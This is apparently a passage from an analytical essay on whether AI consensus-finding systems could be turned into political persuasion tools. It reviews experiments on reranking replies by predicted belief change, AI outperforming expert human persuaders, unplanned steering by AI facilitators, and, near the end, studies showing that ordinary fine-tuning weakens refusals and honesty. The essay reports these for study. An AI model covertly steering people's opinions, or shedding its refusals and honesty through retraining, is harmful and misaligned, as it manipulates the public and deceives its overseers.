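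Now suppose the campaign for lower limits asks the system for a leaflet that carries the campaign's name and makes only accurate claims. The leaflet doesn't claim to report anyone else's opinion, so it can't misreport one. It omits the other side's best points, but readers expect that of a campaign and are less likely to take the leaflet for a balanced account. If the campaign had privately told the system that accidents were falling and asked it to write that they were rising, the leaflet would contain a lie, and MASK includes situations of this kind. But even a perfect honesty constraint would not stop the campaign from using the accurate leaflet, because it contains no lies.

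## How seeking agreement differs from seeking to change minds

A consensus model selects the statement people are most likely to agree with, whereas a campaign needs the message most likely to change their minds. The argument's first premise is that finding agreement and persuading require some of the same skills. To test this premise, we need to know how much the two aims differ and whether a system built to find agreement already changes opinions.

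### Two objectives for one design

The reward model in a consensus system takes a person's written opinion, o, and a draft, m, and predicts how much that person will agree with the draft. A persuader starts with a position to promote, s, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads". Let y₀ be a person's support for s before reading the draft and y₁ their support afterwards. The persuader wants to predict the expected change:

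C(m, o, s) = E[y₁ − y₀], for a person with opinion o who reads m

Agreement is a reader's reaction to the text itself, and researchers can measure it with one rating. Opinion change is a shift in the reader's support for a position that the text may never state, and measuring it takes one rating before the reader sees the text and another after. The score is negative if the message makes the reader less supportive. Some people's opinions would have shifted without any message, but this doesn't affect how a system chooses among drafts for one reader, because the background shift is the same for every draft.

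Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a system that chooses replies by how much they are predicted to change a person's belief. UK adults rated their agreement with a political position, talked with a language model instructed to persuade them of it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a person's belief would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the system generated 12 possible replies, or 20 in a later study, and sent the one with the largest predicted change.

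The Habermas Machine works in much the same way, generating 16 drafts and predicting agreement with them. The two systems differ mainly in their labels, the human responses that each reward model learned to predict.

### A reader at 40

Suppose a resident's support for lower speed limits is 40 on a scale from 0 (completely opposed) to 100 (completely in favour). The resident thinks most limits are right but worries about the street by the school. The campaign has three messages. All the figures are invented.

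| Message | Position it argues for | Reader's agreement | Reader's support afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Most limits are right, but drivers should take more care near schools." | 40 | 100% | 40 |
| "Main roads are fine, but a lower limit where children walk would give drivers more time to stop." | 70 | 50% | 46 |
| "The council should cut every speed limit now." | 100 | 0% | 40 |

An agreement predictor would select the first message, which restates the reader's view without changing it, while a persuasion predictor would select the second, which gets half as much agreement but shifts the reader's view by 6 points. Neither would select the third message, but an agreement predictor would still need changes before it could predict persuasion.

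In these figures, d is the distance between the message's position and the reader's. Agreement is a = 1 − d/60, and the reader moves toward the message by 0.4 × d × a. For the second message, the movement is 0.4 × 30 × 0.5 = 6. Agreement is highest when d is 0, when the reader does not move, and movement is highest when d is 30.

Under this rule, acceptable wording still helps a persuader. If the campaign rewrote the second message so that agreement rose to 60% while the position stayed at 70, the reader would move 7.2 points. An agreement predictor could find the better wording if every draft took the same position. If the positions differed, the predictor would tend to pick the draft that called for the smallest change. A campaign that told the drafting model to argue for lower limits but didn't change the selection rule could end up with a very mild leaflet.

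Real readers may not follow the rule. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to use one of eight persuasive strategies, assigned at random. Two of them resemble what a good mediator does. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing begins by asking about the listener's experiences and listening without judgement. Both persuaded people less than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, while an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. The models may have carried out the first two strategies badly, but the result suggests that appealing to people's own values and experiences matters less to persuasion than the first premise requires.

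### What carries over and what does not

Some of a consensus model's abilities would be useful to a campaign. It can estimate from a paragraph of someone's opinion how that person will react to a text, and it can word a proposal so that people with different concerns will accept it. The 2022 exclusion test gave some evidence of the first ability, since people agreed less with statements written without using their opinions.

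A campaign could also use the same reward model to guess where a person stands, by giving it a paragraph the person wrote and comparing its scores for "We should lower the limit" and "We should keep the limit". Finding which residents are closest to changing their minds would be harder, because the model's scores for different people may not be on the same scale.

The agreement ratings used to train a consensus model can't serve as labels for a persuasion model, and collecting new labels would probably cost more than collecting the original ones. Each participant in the 2022 study rated six drafts, which gives up to 15 pairs to compare. A person can rate six statements for agreement in one sitting, but if they read two persuasive messages, their opinion before the second already includes the effect of the first. A clean comparison therefore requires different people to read each message.

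That takes a lot of people when the differences are small. Suppose one message moves readers 2 points more than another, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points. By the usual formula, a persuader would need about 1,570 readers per message for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2² ≈ 1,570

A reward model can work with fewer readers per message because it learns patterns across many messages. The labels are still imprecise. In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants gave one rating before a conversation and one after, so the reward model had to learn the value of each reply from the result of the whole conversation.

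The Habermas Machine experiments also produced before-and-after ratings, because participants stated their position on each question at the start and end of a session. Tessler and colleagues have published their human data, so a persuader might have some ratings to start with. But the 1,692 participants in the three main sets of groups discussed three questions each, which gives at most 5,076 pairs of ratings. By the second rating, each person had read several statements and written a critique, so a change in position could not be attributed to any one text.

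A consensus model also lacks a fixed direction, since it has no position of its own to promote and what it writes depends on the opinions it receives. An instruction can give the drafting model a direction, but the reward model needs a definition of which changes count as gains. The first premise therefore holds for much of the writing and part of the prediction, but it fails for the selection of a message, the step that distinguishes a consensus model from a model that only writes fluently.

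### Changing the objective without retraining the writer

The selection step is also the easiest part to replace. Someone with a persuasion reward model could use it instead of the model that predicts agreement, without retraining the drafting model.

Hackenburg and colleagues could not fine-tune many of the closed commercial models in their study, so they requested several replies from each and used their own reward model to select one. This made some of those models more persuasive, though the average gain was small. Bakker and colleagues cite research in which reranking worked as well as, or better than, training the model that writes the replies directly toward the objective. Using the objective only to select replies is therefore not necessarily a handicap.

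However, selection is limited to what the writer produces. The commercial models may have gained less because their replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. A consensus writer has a related problem, because its statements tend to stay within the range of the opinions it receives. If it received only the opinion of the reader at 40, most of its drafts would probably stay close to 40, so even a perfect persuasion predictor would help little.

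A campaign could get around this by changing the prompt. It could add its own view as though another participant had written it. The drafts should then fall somewhere between the reader's view and the campaign's, roughly where the second message in the example does. More directly, the campaign could tell the drafting model what to argue for. That might work less well with a specially trained model, since one purpose of the 2022 fine-tuning was to accustom the model to a particular prompt, but a general commercial model would be easier to redirect.

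An operator could also change how the system weighs the participants. Tessler and colleagues (2026) mention this as a way to amplify minority voices, but it could equally amplify people who already hold a sponsor's view. That would move the statement toward the sponsor's view, but it would help the campaign only if people's own views then shifted toward the statement.

### Opinion change in the Habermas Machine experiments

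People changed their opinions after using the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues measured this in 2024 with an index of group agreement, which is the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. The index rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points in the three main sets of groups. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

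Group agreement did not change (−0.5 points, P = 0.64) among a further 372 participants who went through a similar session but rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. The difference between the two kinds of session was statistically significant. The mediated statements therefore seem to have brought people together, though this effect may not be specific to the AI. In an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly in the rounds where they preferred a human mediator's statement to the AI's.

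Participants' own reports show that people can agree with a group statement without changing their minds. They said their view had moved closer to the group's in 30.1% of rounds and had not changed in 60.3%. Yet in 66.6% of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. In more than a third of rounds, then, they preferred the statement without reporting any move toward the group, apparently because it put what they already thought into better words.

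Convergence also differs from persuasion toward a chosen side. Suppose there are two groups of five, one split three to two in favour of lower limits and the other three to two against. After deliberation, the first is four to one in favour and the second four to one against. Group agreement has risen from 20 to 60 in both, but the total supporting lower limits is still five out of ten, so a campaign for either side would have gained no supporters.

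Much of the opinion change in the main experiments was toward the side a group already favoured. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. A sponsor with an unpopular position would, on average, have lost support.

#### Shifts across the citizens' assembly

The online assembly of 200 UK residents gives better evidence of opinions moving in one direction, because every group discussed the same nine questions. Before the sessions, 39% of participants agreed that the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and afterwards 51% did. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%.

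There was weaker evidence that support increased for encouraging national pride (42% to 57%), raising the minimum wage (77% to 85%) and reaching net zero emissions (75% to 80%). Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the accompanying change in ratings could have been due to chance.

These analyses were exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns in the data without having planned to test for them. With nine questions, some of the weaker results may be due to chance. The assembly also had no comparison group that considered the same questions without the machine. The 12-point rise on asylum is therefore a change over time and can't be read as a persuasive effect.

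*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) shows why testing for steering requires a comparison. Participants moved on average toward opposing facial recognition technology and Medicaid work requirements, which make some recipients of US public health insurance work to keep it. The overall change was no different between those who reflected with an AI and those in the two other conditions, so the researchers found no sign that the AI-guided reflection had systematically pushed people either way. Without the other conditions, the change might have looked like steering by the AI.

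Tessler and colleagues also tested for steering by giving each group in the assembly a bias score, the proportion of its statements that fell on the agreeing side of the group's median opinion. If a slant in the language model had caused the shifts, groups with higher scores should have moved further toward agreement. They did not detect such a link (coefficient 0.11, P = 0.152). In the main experiments, they likewise found no link between how often statements favoured the majority and how far people moved toward it (P = 0.37).

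This is useful but not strong evidence against the simplest way to steer a group, which is to publish a tilted statement and wait for people to follow. The coefficient of 0.11 has a standard error of 0.07, so the data are consistent with either no link or a noticeable one. The score measures only which side of the median a statement was on, not any slant in the reasons it included or left out. The researchers also never tilted the statements on purpose. Testing whether an operator could steer people this way would require randomly assigning some groups to statements that leaned toward a sponsor.

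### Steering in the charity experiments

A facilitator can also influence a decision while trying to stay neutral. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 879 participants in groups of three. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed the division by text for five minutes, and then divided it again. The researchers donated $7,200 according to the results and gave more weight to groups that agreed more closely, so participants had a reason to seek consensus.

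The first experiment compared three commercial models as facilitators. The second, with 675 participants, compared discussions that had no facilitator to discussions led by a Gemini model, which was instructed either to summarize the conversation or to look for problems, such as a silent member or hasty agreement, and try to correct them. These facilitators joined a live conversation and had no reward model or simulated election, so they resemble the Habermas Machine in purpose more than in design.

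Neither version of the facilitator significantly improved consensus. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose during discussion by an average of 28.9 points without a facilitator, 31.8 with the summarizer and 26.4 with the problem-spotter. There may have been little room for improvement, because the median group without a facilitator finished with a perfect score.

The Global Fund for Women's share of the money, however, was 3.8 percentage points lower with the summarizer than with no facilitator, and 5.5 points lower with the problem-spotter. Nobody had asked for this shift, and the problem-spotter's instructions included the sentence "You do not lead, persuade, or introduce ideas."

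Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators had this effect by repeating what participants proposed, which could make an unusual division seem more prominent or legitimate. A transcript from the first experiment shows how this might happen. Three people were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. One favoured 40, 40 and 20, and another gave everything to the animal charities. After the first person said that 50 for each animal charity would also be fine, the facilitator proposed 50, 50 and 0 and repeated the figures until everyone accepted.

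The steering results are exploratory, and the researchers did not choose the sample size to test them. Nine charities and two facilitators give 18 possible comparisons, so a few differences should appear by chance. The reported result (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons. But its significance would be overstated if the analysis treated the three members of each group as independent, since they had just agreed on a division. Gemini also seemed to raise donations to an animal charity in the first experiment, but this evidence is weaker because every group in that experiment had a facilitator and the comparison groups came from the second experiment.

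The paper also reports that participants trusted the process more under the same conditions in which facilitators influenced the outcome. If so, people would be less likely to suspect that influence when it was present. But the published questionnaire has no question about trust. Average satisfaction was 4.5 out of 5 with and without a facilitator, and the average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one.

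In the experiments, participants preferred having a facilitator, often because it seemed to include everyone, although speaking turns were no more evenly shared. People can evidently like a process that shifts their decisions, but these results don't establish that participants trusted it more.

Nobody chose the direction of the shift, which is the main limitation for a persuader. A mediator's habits can affect an outcome, since one facilitator happened to lower a charity's share by 5.5 points. But this doesn't show that an operator could choose a charity in advance and raise its share by the same amount.

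### When influence costs agreement

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the trade-off between agreement and influence more directly in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. People and AI agents described the same abstract figure over 40 rounds. In each round, randomly paired partners wrote descriptions separately and then saw each other's. The researchers measured consensus by how similar the descriptions were at the end.

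Groups reached similar levels of consensus whether agents made up 12.5% or 75% of their members, but they agreed on very different descriptions. In the groups with few agents, people described the shape by what it resembled, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit". In the groups with many agents, the shared description listed parts such as "triangle" and "square", and its ideas came entirely from the agents. A consensus score alone would not have shown whose description the group adopted.

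The researchers then used prompts to change the agents' behaviour in groups where a third of the members were agents. They calculated the ratio of the agents' share of the group's final concepts to their share of its final words. This ratio was 0.60 for agents with no special instructions. Agents told to adopt more of their partners' descriptions left consensus about as strong as before, but the ratio fell to 0.34. Agents told to keep to their own descriptions weakened consensus by 9.6%, and the ratio rose to 1.30.

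In this game, the more stubborn agents influenced the group's ideas more than the accommodating ones did, but they reduced agreement. That fits the example of the reader at 40, where the most agreeable message changed nothing. The comparison with politics is loose, because the agents were members of the group rather than mediators, and the players weren't already committed to calling the shape a rabbit.

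## How much prompting and training increase a model's persuasiveness

Giving a consensus model a persuasive objective would matter little if it barely affected how far people's views moved. The best evidence comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who built the system that chooses replies by predicted belief change. *Science* published their paper, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The preprint reports three experiments, run between December 2024 and May 2025, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

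### How the researchers measured persuasion

The researchers randomly assigned each participant an issue. Participants used three items, each scored from 0 to 100, to rate their agreement with a position before and after talking to a model about the issue. They also explained their initial view in writing. A control group answered the same items but had no persuasive conversation.

The researchers compared the two groups' average final ratings, adjusting for people's initial ratings. An effect of 10 points means the average person finished 10 points closer to the model's position than a similar person in the control group. It does not mean 10% of people changed sides.

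The researchers also randomly assigned which model each participant talked to, which persuasive strategy the model used, and whether it had any training in persuasion, so they could measure the effect of each. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and the rates may have differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers assumed that these people had not changed their minds.

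The average condition had an effect of 9.4 points. The table shows how much several changes to the system added, in percentage points.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Reranking by predicted belief change, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Training to imitate successful conversations, open-weight models | 0.3 (could be chance) |
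| Reranking by predicted belief change, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computation in pretraining, all models | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.9 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4.5 | 3.6 |

These gains can combine, at least in part. The researchers used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the language model, its training and its instructions. Those conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with the position.

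### Changing the instruction

The easiest change is a new prompt. A plain instruction to persuade had an effect of 8.34 points, while an instruction to rely on facts and evidence had a 27% larger effect, at 10.60 points. The next-best strategy beat the plain instruction by only 1.37 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gain to the number of factual claims. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies, but a smaller share of its claims were accurate. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but its uncertainty range runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the data are consistent with anything from a very weak link to a nearly perfect one.

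The result also didn't fully hold up when Chen and colleagues, who compared commercial chatbots with campaign adverts, tested the same instruction on four newer models in August 2025. They measured the share of people who supported a policy afterwards, so their figures aren't directly comparable with movement on a 100-point scale. On immigration, the instruction to use facts had an effect of 19.6 percentage points, compared with 21.0 for a plain instruction. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.9 and 13.3.

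The models responded differently to the instruction to use facts, which the averages don't show. The instruction cut GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. The other three models gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. Newer models may already argue mostly with facts when simply asked to persuade, so the instruction would add little. A campaign would have to test its prompt on each new model, because a prompt that worked on one might not work on another.

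### Training for persuasion

A campaign with an open-weight model can also train it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two methods, separately and together, on Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion weights. In the first, they fine-tuned the model to imitate conversations that had changed people's minds. In the second, called reranking, they chose from several candidate replies the one predicted to change the person's beliefs most.

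Reranking added 2.32 points, while imitation added 0.26, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Combining them had no detectable extra benefit. Reranking raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 without reranking.

Bakker and colleagues found the reverse for agreement in 2022, when fine-tuning the writer on highly rated drafts helped more than selection did. One possible reason is the quality of the labels. A large change of opinion after a conversation may depend more on the person than on anything the model wrote, so a model that imitates such conversations may copy much that had no effect.

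The small model's result is the study's most worrying one for anyone relying on developers' safeguards, since people can run a model of that size on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that even actors with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. But the system they tested also used a larger reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, which OpenAI can refuse or withdraw. The Habermas Machine's reward model has only 1.4 billion weights, which shows that a small model can learn to predict agreement, but we don't yet know whether one could predict changes of belief well enough.

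Reranking increased the persuasiveness of commercial models much less. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third. The researchers think their method could work better, because it chose only among replies that followed the same assigned strategy. A system that could also choose between strategies would have more varied replies to select from.

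The persuasion system selected a reply at every turn of conversations that averaged seven turns, whereas a consensus model selects one statement from 16 drafts. If the gain from reranking builds up over a conversation, a single selection would capture only part of it. The study did not test reranking on single messages.

### How much a larger model adds

Larger models were more persuasive, but the increase was gradual. Each tenfold rise in the computation used for pretraining added 1.59 points across all models. It added 1.83 points among open-weight models that the researchers had given identical conversational training, which makes for a cleaner comparison. On that second estimate, matching the gain from reranking by size alone would take about 19 times as much computation:

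10^(2.32 / 1.83) ≈ 19

Among models that companies had trained themselves, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness (0.32 points per tenfold increase, with a range from −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, although both were probably much bigger. It was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger difference than any gain the researchers got from their own prompts or training. The researchers believe the two versions differ only in the training that OpenAI gave them after pretraining, but OpenAI has not published what it changed.

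This weakens the argument's third premise, that a repurposed consensus model would persuade people better than the tools a persuader already has. A campaign that spent months building a reward model might gain less than one that switched to a newer commercial chatbot.

### Short texts and conversations

Consensus models usually produce short texts; the Habermas Machine's statements averaged 126 words. In two experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking to the model that had written it. Conversation was more persuasive than reading the message, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5.

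Those percentages imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41 and 3.60 / 0.52). A short text therefore had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation and took much less of the reader's time. But the models wrote these messages to persuade, and a statement written to win a group's endorsement would probably move people less.

Other research has found less benefit from interaction. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that, on controversial US issues, messages designed to make people think through interaction were not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their own study was much larger. A smaller experiment could easily miss a three-point difference, so the two results may be compatible.

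A campaign that only wants short texts has even less reason to seek out a large model. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports a 2024 experiment in which 25,982 US adults gave their views on a policy, some after reading one message of 150 to 250 words. The messages came from human researchers or from 24 language models of different sizes. Each increase in model size brought a smaller gain in persuasiveness than the one before.

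Besides the group statement that the public sees, some consultation platforms have an AI moderator that asks questions or an agent that interviews each user. Given the advantage of conversation, new instructions for the interviewer could affect opinions more than a slanted statement would. Other participants would also be less likely to notice, since each sees only their own interview.

### AI against expert persuaders

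The 2025 experiments compared AI systems with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four further experiments that compared AI systems with skilled people. The researchers ran them at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

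Three of the experiments covered opinions on ten UK policies. The AI systems were commercial models told to use facts, the instruction that had worked best in 2025. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best in most groups. To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies and did an average of eight hours of paid research. Canvassers from a UK fundraising firm also took part, and they had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

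| Persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best performers (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching (43) | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness improved by 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance.

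#### Speed and length

The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second. When the researchers made some of the AI systems roughly match the debaters' message length and response time, the AI became 4.2 points less persuasive and lost its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a range from −1.7 to 1.6).

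The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37. People's ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it had understood them fell roughly half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. That figure is less reliable because it is based on only 13 averages, but it agrees with the findings of 2025.

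The researchers restricted length and speed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more. Only length is relevant to a consensus model, because readers receive its statement already printed. A system trained to condense five people's opinions into one acceptable paragraph has learned to leave out most of the detail that seems to make AI persuasive. That counts against the first premise, that finding agreement and persuading draw on common skills.

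Experiments like these also produce the data a persuader would need to train a reward model. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts but withheld the rest under a UK AI Security Institute policy. They explain that the transcripts often contain personal data, and that someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train persuasion models.

### Opinions and actions

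In the fourth experiment, participants talked about the charity Save the Children with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, which had raised money for the charity for seven years. Participants could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

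The gap of 14.7 pence is well established (range 11.3 to 18.1), but the ratio is less certain because the canvassers' effect could have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type, and might do better in person. A decision about £1 is weak evidence about large or regular gifts.

A campaign that wants action may need a different system from one that wants to change opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked UK adults to sign real petitions with their name and email address. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Telling the model to use facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for increasing support for a petition, but the worst for getting people to sign it, raising the share who signed by 16.2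 points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised that share the most, by 23.7 points.

The effects on opinions and on signing were not significantly correlated across the eight strategies (0.18), or across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first study (0.05). Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link, especially when their effects on signing were so similar. Still, a reward model that predicts belief change may be a poor guide for a campaign that wants signatures, and the campaign would have to collect labels for signing as well.

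Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among those who did. A consensus model might be more useful for mobilising supporters than for winning over opponents, because its reward model can estimate from a person's writing whether they already agree.

### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o. Between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. These figures are for conversations, and the effect of a short text may fade at a different rate.

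Persuasion without AI can also last. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, an AI conversation about immigration moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the effect was still 0.21 points five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher talking about his students had almost the same effect at both times (0.35 and 0.20).

Most of the effect disappears over longer periods. In the experiment with expert persuaders, 2,782 participants rated the policies again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could be due to chance. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.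 A campaign would therefore gain most from conversations held shortly before a vote, or would have to repeat them.

### Whether voters would read on

All these experiments paid people to take part. People who have agreed to a paid survey will read a stranger's arguments about prison policy, but voters scrolling on their phones may not. Payment alone doesn't explain why the 2025 participants kept going, since they could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee and continued for seven on average. But they had already chosen to take part in research, which most voters never do.

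The 2025 *Framework* paper tested this problem directly by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms. One version of the advert offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

The paper nevertheless estimates that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video adverts. That comparison depends on a generous assumption. It gives the chatbot the full effect measured in the survey, but gives the video only 1% of its survey effect, to allow for inattentive viewers. The researchers had asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect would survive outside a survey, and the median answer was 14%. With that figure, an advert that costs 5 cents per viewing and has a lasting survey effect of 5 percentage points would cost about $7 per persuaded voter:

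$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

The video would then be far cheaper than the chatbot. More persuasive models have come out since, but they still can't persuade people who never start a conversation with them.

Opponents can also make a model less persuasive by calling it biased. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 people in the US discussed an economic misconception they held with GPT-4.1, which tried to correct it. A short warning that the model was biased against the person's party reduced the correction by 28%. Most of the effect remained, but a rival campaign could repeat such a warning many times.

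Low engagement reduces the average effect of conversations more than that of short texts. Suppose one in ten people who receive a leaflet read it and change their opinion by 7 points, while 0.9% of people who see an advert start a conversation and change theirs by 10. Average opinion then shifts by 0.7 points among everyone who receives the leaflet and by 0.09 among everyone who sees the advert. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and both effects would probably be smaller outside a survey. Still, a consensus model's short output is not necessarily a weakness when people pay little attention.

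The low response to adverts is not much of an obstacle for the operator of a consultation platform, because residents may already be answering an AI moderator's questions.

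## What happens to honesty when a model is retrained

Retraining a model to persuade may also change how truthful it is. The argument's second premise is that a persuader can cheaply remove whatever keeps a consensus model from persuading. If honesty is what keeps the model from persuading, the premise depends on whether retraining makes the model less honest and whether a campaign would gain anything from that.

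### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Most research on how fine-tuning affects a model's safety has tested refusals rather than honesty. In 2023, researchers found that fine-tuning on a handful of examples could undo a model's refusals. More recent studies show that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakens refusals, even when nobody intends it to.

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models, a Llama and a Mistral, on Dolly and Alpaca, two widely used collections of general instructions and answers. They excluded anything related to safety from the training data. They then gave each model 440 requests that a safe model should refuse, such as writing threats or insults, and counted how often it complied. Compliance rose substantially in every case.

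The size of the increase was hard to measure precisely. The researchers repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, the number that controls randomness in training. The largest gap was in the Llama model, which complied with 73% of the requests after training with one seed and 82% with another. Results also varied when the researchers tested the same model twice. When asked to write something cruel about Asian students, one model scolded the user in its first reply and wrote racist remarks in its second. Researchers who train and test each model only once could therefore mistake a chance difference of several percentage points for a real one.

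Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions. Compliance then rose much less, which suggests that training on unfamiliar text raises compliance more than the training procedure itself does. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned their consensus model on its own highly rated drafts. Building a consensus model from a commercial assistant in the same way might therefore weaken the assistant's refusals only slightly.

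Fine-tuning on school maths problems can have a similar effect. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), it substantially reduced the safety of a Gemma model and a Llama model, though less than harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts an output-side mechanism that produces refusals, and that this is why refusals are both easy to lose and possible to recover. If that is right, a model that loses its refusals may still keep its knowledge and its tendency to report it truthfully.

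### Why lost refusals do not prove lost honesty

Refusal tests measure whether a model complied, not whether what it wrote was true. An assistant that refused to write political leaflets before fine-tuning may write an accurate one afterward.

Compliance is also a poor guide to how harmful a reply is. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. The Mistral model listed insults, while the Llama model only made a gloomy remark about the economy, but the automatic judge counted both as complying. A separate tool estimated the chance that a reader would find each reply toxic at 0.90 for the Mistral model and 0.04 for the Llama model.

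Refusal and honesty overlap when someone asks a model for a falsehood. The MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, doesn't count a refusal as a lie. Suppose a model receives 100 requests to mislead. It refuses 40, lies in 30 cases and tells the truth in 30. Fine-tuning then removes the refusals, and the 40 new answers divide evenly between lies and truth. The model now lies in 50 cases instead of 30, although the share of its answers that are lies is still half. A fall in a model's honesty score can therefore come partly from lost refusals.

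They also overlap when a model doesn't know the answer, because declining is then the honest response. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary factual questions and answers. Afterwards it was much more likely to invent a response to a question it could not answer.

The researchers tested whether the model could still tell which questions it could answer. They trained a simple classifier on its internal activity, and it still separated answerable from unanswerable questions well, as did one trained on the original model. After 60 further training steps on examples of honest answers, the model again admitted ignorance much more often. Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had damaged the expression of this knowledge, not the knowledge itself. The classifier results show only that the information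 was present, but the quick recovery supports their conclusion.

A consensus model with this fault could fill gaps in residents' knowledge with confident guesses. An operator who noticed the fault could probably fix it easily, but a campaign that wanted confident leaflets would have no reason to.

### Honesty scores after fine-tuning

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, measured honesty more directly by running parts of MASK on models before and after fine-tuning. They used three of its categories, which *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* defines as follows:

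- **Provided facts:** the prompt privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else.
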